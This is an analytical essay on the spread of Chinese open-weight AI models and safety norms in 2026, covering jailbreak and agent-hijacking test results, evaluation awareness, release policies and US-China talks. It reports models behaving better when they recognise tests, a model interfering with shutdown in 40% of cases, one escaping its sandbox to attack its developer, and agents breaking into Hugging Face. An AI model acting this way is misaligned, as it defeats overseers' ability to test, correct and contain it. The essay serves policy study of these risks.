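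Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents using it were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Because CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, these results reflect the company's training without its filters. Some of the American models were available only as hosted services, whose filters may have contributed to the gap.

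CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. NIST reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of American reference models did. The model appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

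Loose safeguards can also help defenders. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests. An investigator's requests can look like an attacker's, so a stricter refusal policy in GLM-5.2 would probably have blocked some of this work too.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 makes malicious actors significantly more capable, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

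Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the claim about the model's ability has independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The comparison of safeguards is less fair, because Claude's users can't remove the protections that Anthropic runs on its own servers, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without Z.ai's. Part of the difference therefore comes from publishing the weights, and better refusal training would have reduced it but not eliminated it.

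### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in ordinary use. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested this assumption on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It used a well-known test from Anthropic that places a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or continued operation (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). The laboratory then measured "evaluation awareness", or how far a model recognises that it is being tested.

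Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports awareness scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. DeepSeek's V4 Pro produced reasoning that described the test scenario as probably fictional. Neo Research links the rise to the models' general progress, so it could have happened without developers deliberately training for it.

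A hypothetical example shows how this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, but in only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate is

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 11\%,$$

although the rate in ordinary use is 20%. If a later version recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 6.5%. The new version looks much safer but behaves in exactly the same way with real users.

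The error could also go the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along and misbehave more than it would with a real user. Concordia AI and Fangcun both saw frequent signs of test awareness in DeepSeek's models and urged caution, so the shutdown figures could be too low or too high.

Models' awareness of being tested probably affects familiar tests the most. Concordia AI singled out two widely used benchmarks, one on misaligned agents and one on resistance to shutdown. Descriptions of such tests are widely available online, and a model's pre-training data may include them. New and unpublished scenarios should give more reliable results, but other researchers can't repeat those tests or compare them with earlier ones. Awareness is also hard to detect when a model doesn't express it in its answer or reasoning.

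### New release practices in 2026

Until 2026, Chinese labs usually either published a model's weights or kept them private. In the second half of that year, several companies began to delay releasing weights, restrict particular uses or hold back certain abilities.

| Company | Measure | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Offered GLM-5.3 as a service before publishing the weights | Applied |
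| Moonshot AI | Limits on using Kimi for offensive hacking | Announced in October |
| MiniMax | Some of M4's abilities left out of the public version | Applied, according to the company |
| DeepSeek | Outside assessment of V4 Pro 0813 | Completed and published |
| DeepSeek | Separate approval for hosting a model and publishing its weights | Policy for future releases |

In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and publicly gave safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab doing so. On the day it announced the model, Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 had already found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

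The plan resembled what Anthropic had done in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave that model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The main difference is that Z.ai intended to publish its model's weights eventually. By mid-September CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the delay seems to have lasted about a month at most. The delay gave defenders some time to fix flaws, but it didn't make the published model safer.

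Moonshot's limits are harder to assess. Concordia AI reported at the end of October that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi. If the limits work through filters or account checks, they cover only Moonshot's own service. Ma (2026) writes in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly introduced restrictions too.

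Ma reports that in MiniMax's own tests, its M4 model broke published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. The model also combined several flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them. MiniMax says it restricted some abilities in the general release and will provide them separately to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions.

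The protection this gives depends on whether MiniMax trained the public version to refuse certain tasks or kept it from learning to do them, which would be harder to undo. Outside tests of M4 without any guardrails would help show which is closer to the truth.

DeepSeek's policy, published on December 3, is the most systematic of these changes. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval to host a model no longer includes approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

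| Tier | Dangerous ability in an area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

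Red lines are levels of risk that a developer shouldn't cross. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly. The framework is voluntary, but DeepSeek, a leading company, has now included part of it in its release rules, much as labs adopt each other's training methods.

DeepSeek also promises to remove its external guardrails and retest a model in all four areas before publishing any weights. This addresses the main weakness of tests on hosted models, because it tests the model as people will download it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the teams that test models must be independent of those that manage releases. Future model cards, the descriptions published with a model, will have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish.

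Still, the tiers mainly measure what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 weaker than the best open models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek reached the same conclusion under its new rules, the model would be L1 and eligible for the standard procedure, even though it interfered with shutdown in 40% of cases. The test without guardrails might reveal that behaviour, but a poor result wouldn't by itself move the model to a higher tier.

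The tiers also shift as other companies publish stronger models. Suppose a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at cyberattacks than any existing open model, which makes it L2. If a rival then releases a stronger open model, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is no less dangerous than before. The reasoning is that publishing a weaker model adds little risk when criminals can already download a better one. This is true of each release considered alone, but the least cautious lab can then lower the requirements for everyone who follows this approach.

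DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full safety analysis for L3 models, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. Outsiders may therefore learn that a model passed but be unable to check how close it came to a red line. The labs also appear to have acted without a legal order. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing didn't consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk, so the government might not object if a lab later drops its own restrictions.

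## What the spread means for safety norms outside China

DeepSeek's release policy applies only to DeepSeek, but people outside China download its models. Governments and developers elsewhere therefore have reason to care whether Chinese labs share their safety norms, meaning their expectations about what a developer should test, disclose or withhold. Observers of the spread of Chinese models and methods have reached four different conclusions, some of which could be true together.

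### Common methods as common ground

People who train and test models in the same way can discuss risks in the same terms, even if their governments distrust each other. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, see signs of this in a network of Chinese institutions whose members present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They say the network shows how ideas about AI safety can "naturally diffuse across different political systems" without a treaty.

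Open weights give the two sides another reason to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing their misuse "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. Its priorities include testing what a model can do after someone retrains it, making models reliably unlearn dangerous abilities, and tracing harmful models back to their origin. Researchers in Beijing and London could work on all these problems without agreeing about politics.

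Some of this exchange is already happening. Singer and colleagues mention SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark by Chinese scientists that covers requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites Concordia AI's risk framework and earlier paper on responsible open-sourcing, along with work from Britain's AI Security Institute and a position statement by American engineers.

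However, labs that share a test can still disagree about what to do with the result. Anthropic and Z.ai both knew they had models that were good at finding security flaws, but only Z.ai published the weights. Even companies in the same country find it hard to test each other's work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. If Chinese and Western labs ran the same tests for several years, got similar results and still had no common rule about when to hold a model back, the hopeful view would be hard to defend.

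### Methods without testing or disclosure

But Singer and colleagues also found in June 2025 that the Chinese network had "yet to translate this engagement into substantive AI safety–oriented domestic policies", particularly on rigorous testing of China's most advanced models. Training software shows a similar gap. LLaMA Factory added SimPO within days but still doesn't list Safe RLHF.

Incentives explain much of this. A lab that adopts GRPO gets a better model, whereas publishing a bad safety result mostly helps other people, including the lab's competitors, and may lose it customers. Unlike good algorithms, testing and disclosure therefore need outside pressure to spread, such as a law or a demanding buyer.

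DeepSeek is the best counterexample, since it commissioned outside testing and adopted another organisation's red lines, apparently without a legal order. Safety practices have also spread between companies elsewhere. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary, so pressure to test and disclose is weak outside China too.

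The next round of flagship releases should help to settle whether safety disclosure has also spread, only more slowly than the algorithms. It will have spread if several Chinese labs, rather than one careful company, publish safety results on launch day for the exact model they release, with no new law requiring it.

### State-approved content and security risks

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is mainly concerned about the threat to the United States. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and describes two ways their models could do harm. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could use them directly, for example in cyber operations or surveillance. Widespread adoption could also "embed CCP ideology and security vulnerabilities into foreign systems", even if Beijing took no further action.

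CNAS wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. This argument is sound, and by the same reasoning DeepSeek's tiers have a weakness, because they depend on comparisons with rival models.

There is evidence for both the ideology and the vulnerabilities. CNAS cites US government tests of whether DeepSeek's agents could be hijacked, and Ko found that Qwen still leaned towards Beijing after it stopped refusing to answer. A company that downloads a model to answer customers' emails is unlikely to test for either problem.

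The argument is weaker on causes. CNAS says the most significant risks come from China's political system, but Chinese companies all work under that system and their models still differ in security. GLM-5.2, for example, seemed harder to hijack than its Chinese rivals, which suggests that a company's effort matters a great deal. Political content also doesn't spread reliably, since R1's distilled models kept hardly any of its refusals.

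CNAS also says that ideological alignment with the party is deepening with every new model. Researchers could check this by asking successive releases from each company the same questions. They could also compare Chinese open models with other open models of similar size and age, all without filters. If the Chinese models were no easier to hijack and no more partisan, the claim about the political system would fail, although any model capable of serious attacks would still be dangerous.

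CNAS says such testing is too slow. By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after release. CNAS wants an assessment within 72 hours of release. That would be quick for a government, but many people would already have downloaded the weights by then.

### Openness as a safety norm

Supporters of open models argue that publishing weights is itself a safety practice. In September 2026 Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hugging Face had needed a Chinese open model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

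Independent researchers also need access to models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence against cyberattacks, but that academics who study the attacks themselves find it much harder to get. With open weights, they don't need a company's permission. Open weights also allowed researchers to separate R1's trained refusals from the filters in DeepSeek's service, and let Perplexity retrain the model.

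Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers won't stop criminals elsewhere from getting something similar.

The best reply is that attackers can inspect and modify a model as easily as anyone else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Closed models aren't immune either, since the paper also cites a team that removed one's protections through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company can change or shut down that service, while it can't recall published weights that others have already downloaded.

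Repairs don't spread well either. When volunteers fix an open-source program, many users routinely install the update, but Perplexity's retrained R1 did nothing for people who kept the original. The case for openness would be much weaker if most people were still running faulty copies long after someone published a repair. Download counts can't show whether this is happening, because they don't record which version people still use.

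Most of the prominent participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it. MAIAM lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open weights and Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of closed frontier models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their own systems, and Roytburg points out that rich companies could most easily afford the extensive testing they propose. The US telecommunications agency NTIA took a middle position in 2024, concluding that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

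### How a norm crosses borders

A safety norm can reach another country without a treaty, through the default settings of software, and users may never notice it. OpenRLHF's example for training a reward model is probably one case, since it seems to include Peking University's safety comparisons. A library could spread a testing norm in the same way, by running a short safety test after fine-tuning unless the user switched it off.

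Benchmarks spread when developers start to expect scores from each other. For example, DeepSeek and Moonshot both report scores on Alibaba's Chinese version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. An American way of measuring factual accuracy thus became customary among Chinese rivals without any agreement between them. Developers publish few safety benchmark results, which shows that they don't yet expect them from each other.

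Buyers can refuse to buy a developer's products. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice, which extends the ban to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, and that South Korea restricted it on government computers in February 2025 over worries about data.

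The order has legal force, but the norm it sets depends on who made a model rather than how well anyone tested it, so DeepSeek can't get back onto the approved lists just by publishing better safety results. The ban seems to cover a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, but it's unclear whether it also covers another company's model that learned from that one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products built on DeepSeek are hard to track. If an agency instead asked every supplier for test results without filters, both Chinese and American companies would have a reason to produce them.

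Standards bodies have made contact with Chinese developers, but the two sides are still some way from a shared rule. Tao (2026) interviewed Debora Comparin in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*. Comparin co-chairs an initiative on identity and trust for AI agents at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. She had come to the November summit in Wuzhen to find out what Chinese developers were building and how their agents could work with those from elsewhere.

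In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes how it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others. If the organisation starts writing standards, Chinese practices could spread through much of the world while the gap with the West widens.

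Researchers cooperate most openly on the *International AI Safety Report*. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are among its senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that reviewed drafts, but none of the Chinese companies that publish leading open models. Chinese safety researchers are thus part of the international discussion, but the Chinese developers whose decisions matter most are largely missing from the work on this report.

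### Responsibility after release

Many safety rules assume that a developer stays in control of its model and can screen customers, watch for abuse, add safeguards when it discovers new dangers and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The developer gives up these powers over any copy that someone else runs.

This is more serious because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. The report has a chapter on open-weight models in its part on risk management, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't assign the duty to anyone. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" essential for developing countries, along with fair access to computing power and data.

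Several other parties could take over some of the work.

| Party | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Remove dangerous training data, test without filters, delay or withhold the weights | Can't change copies after release |
| Hosting site, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope | Ask for test results, label or remove altered models | People can share the files elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Test models before offering them, filter requests, check customers | Has no view of private hardware |
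| Deployer | Limit what an agent may do, isolate it, keep records | A malicious deployer won't do any of this |

Cloud providers are in a good position to test models for security because they stand between the developer and many of its customers. Microsoft, for instance, offers R1 through its Azure service. CNAS recommends that the Department of Commerce establish good practices for security testing by providers that host models from untrusted developers. These practices would be useful for models from any country.

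Deployers have the most influence over what an agent can do. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it works in. Fangcun's shutdown tests support this, because a simple instruction that any deployer could add stopped most of the resistance. Chinese law already places its main duties on whoever offers a service to the public.

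A small firm that adapts a Qwen model can't run dozens of evaluations, and may not know which ones matter. A more realistic arrangement would be for the model's original developer to publish results for the bare weights, and for the deployer to be responsible for the permissions and filters it adds. Neither can do much about a criminal who runs the model on a private server. For the most dangerous abilities, what the developer decides before release still matters more than anything done afterwards.

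### China's safety network

The Chinese network that Singer and colleagues studied is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

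The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came largely from abroad. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced their own institutes. Chinese experts then began to argue for an equivalent, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. Having a network instead of a single institute let the government avoid choosing between them.

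The British and American safety institutes test advanced models. China adopted the idea of a national safety institute without this function, which is the most important one. As of June 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government, although several of its members ran their own tests. Its leaders said the government supported it, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

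Some of the people involved are worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues think the government is motivated more by wanting a voice in global discussions than by such worries, and that economic growth remains its priority.

CnAISDA was expected to matter less as an organisation than through the influence it gave its members. The red lines in DeepSeek's release policy fit that prediction, since Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member, helped write the framework they come from. But the laboratory was already working on safety before the network existed, so it is unclear whether membership played any part.

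### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first session took place in September, around a meeting in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations of AI theft.

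Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so neither side has committed to much. Days earlier, Donald Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

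Bessent was more specific in November, before the next summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Of everything on the agenda, this exchange would most directly affect what Chinese and American labs do.

Bessent afterwards emphasised a different result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and doesn't mention the exchange on testing. He also calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says that America's lead is the best defence against them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither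 side has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it too lacks detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that there are no public details on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Under Bessent's idea, each country would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That makes sense for a model on a company's servers, where the company is likely to notice first. But if someone in a third country altered a Qwen model and used it to attack a hospital in Ohio, Alibaba might not know. Beijing would then have no warning to send, and the Americans would probably find out before anyone in China did.
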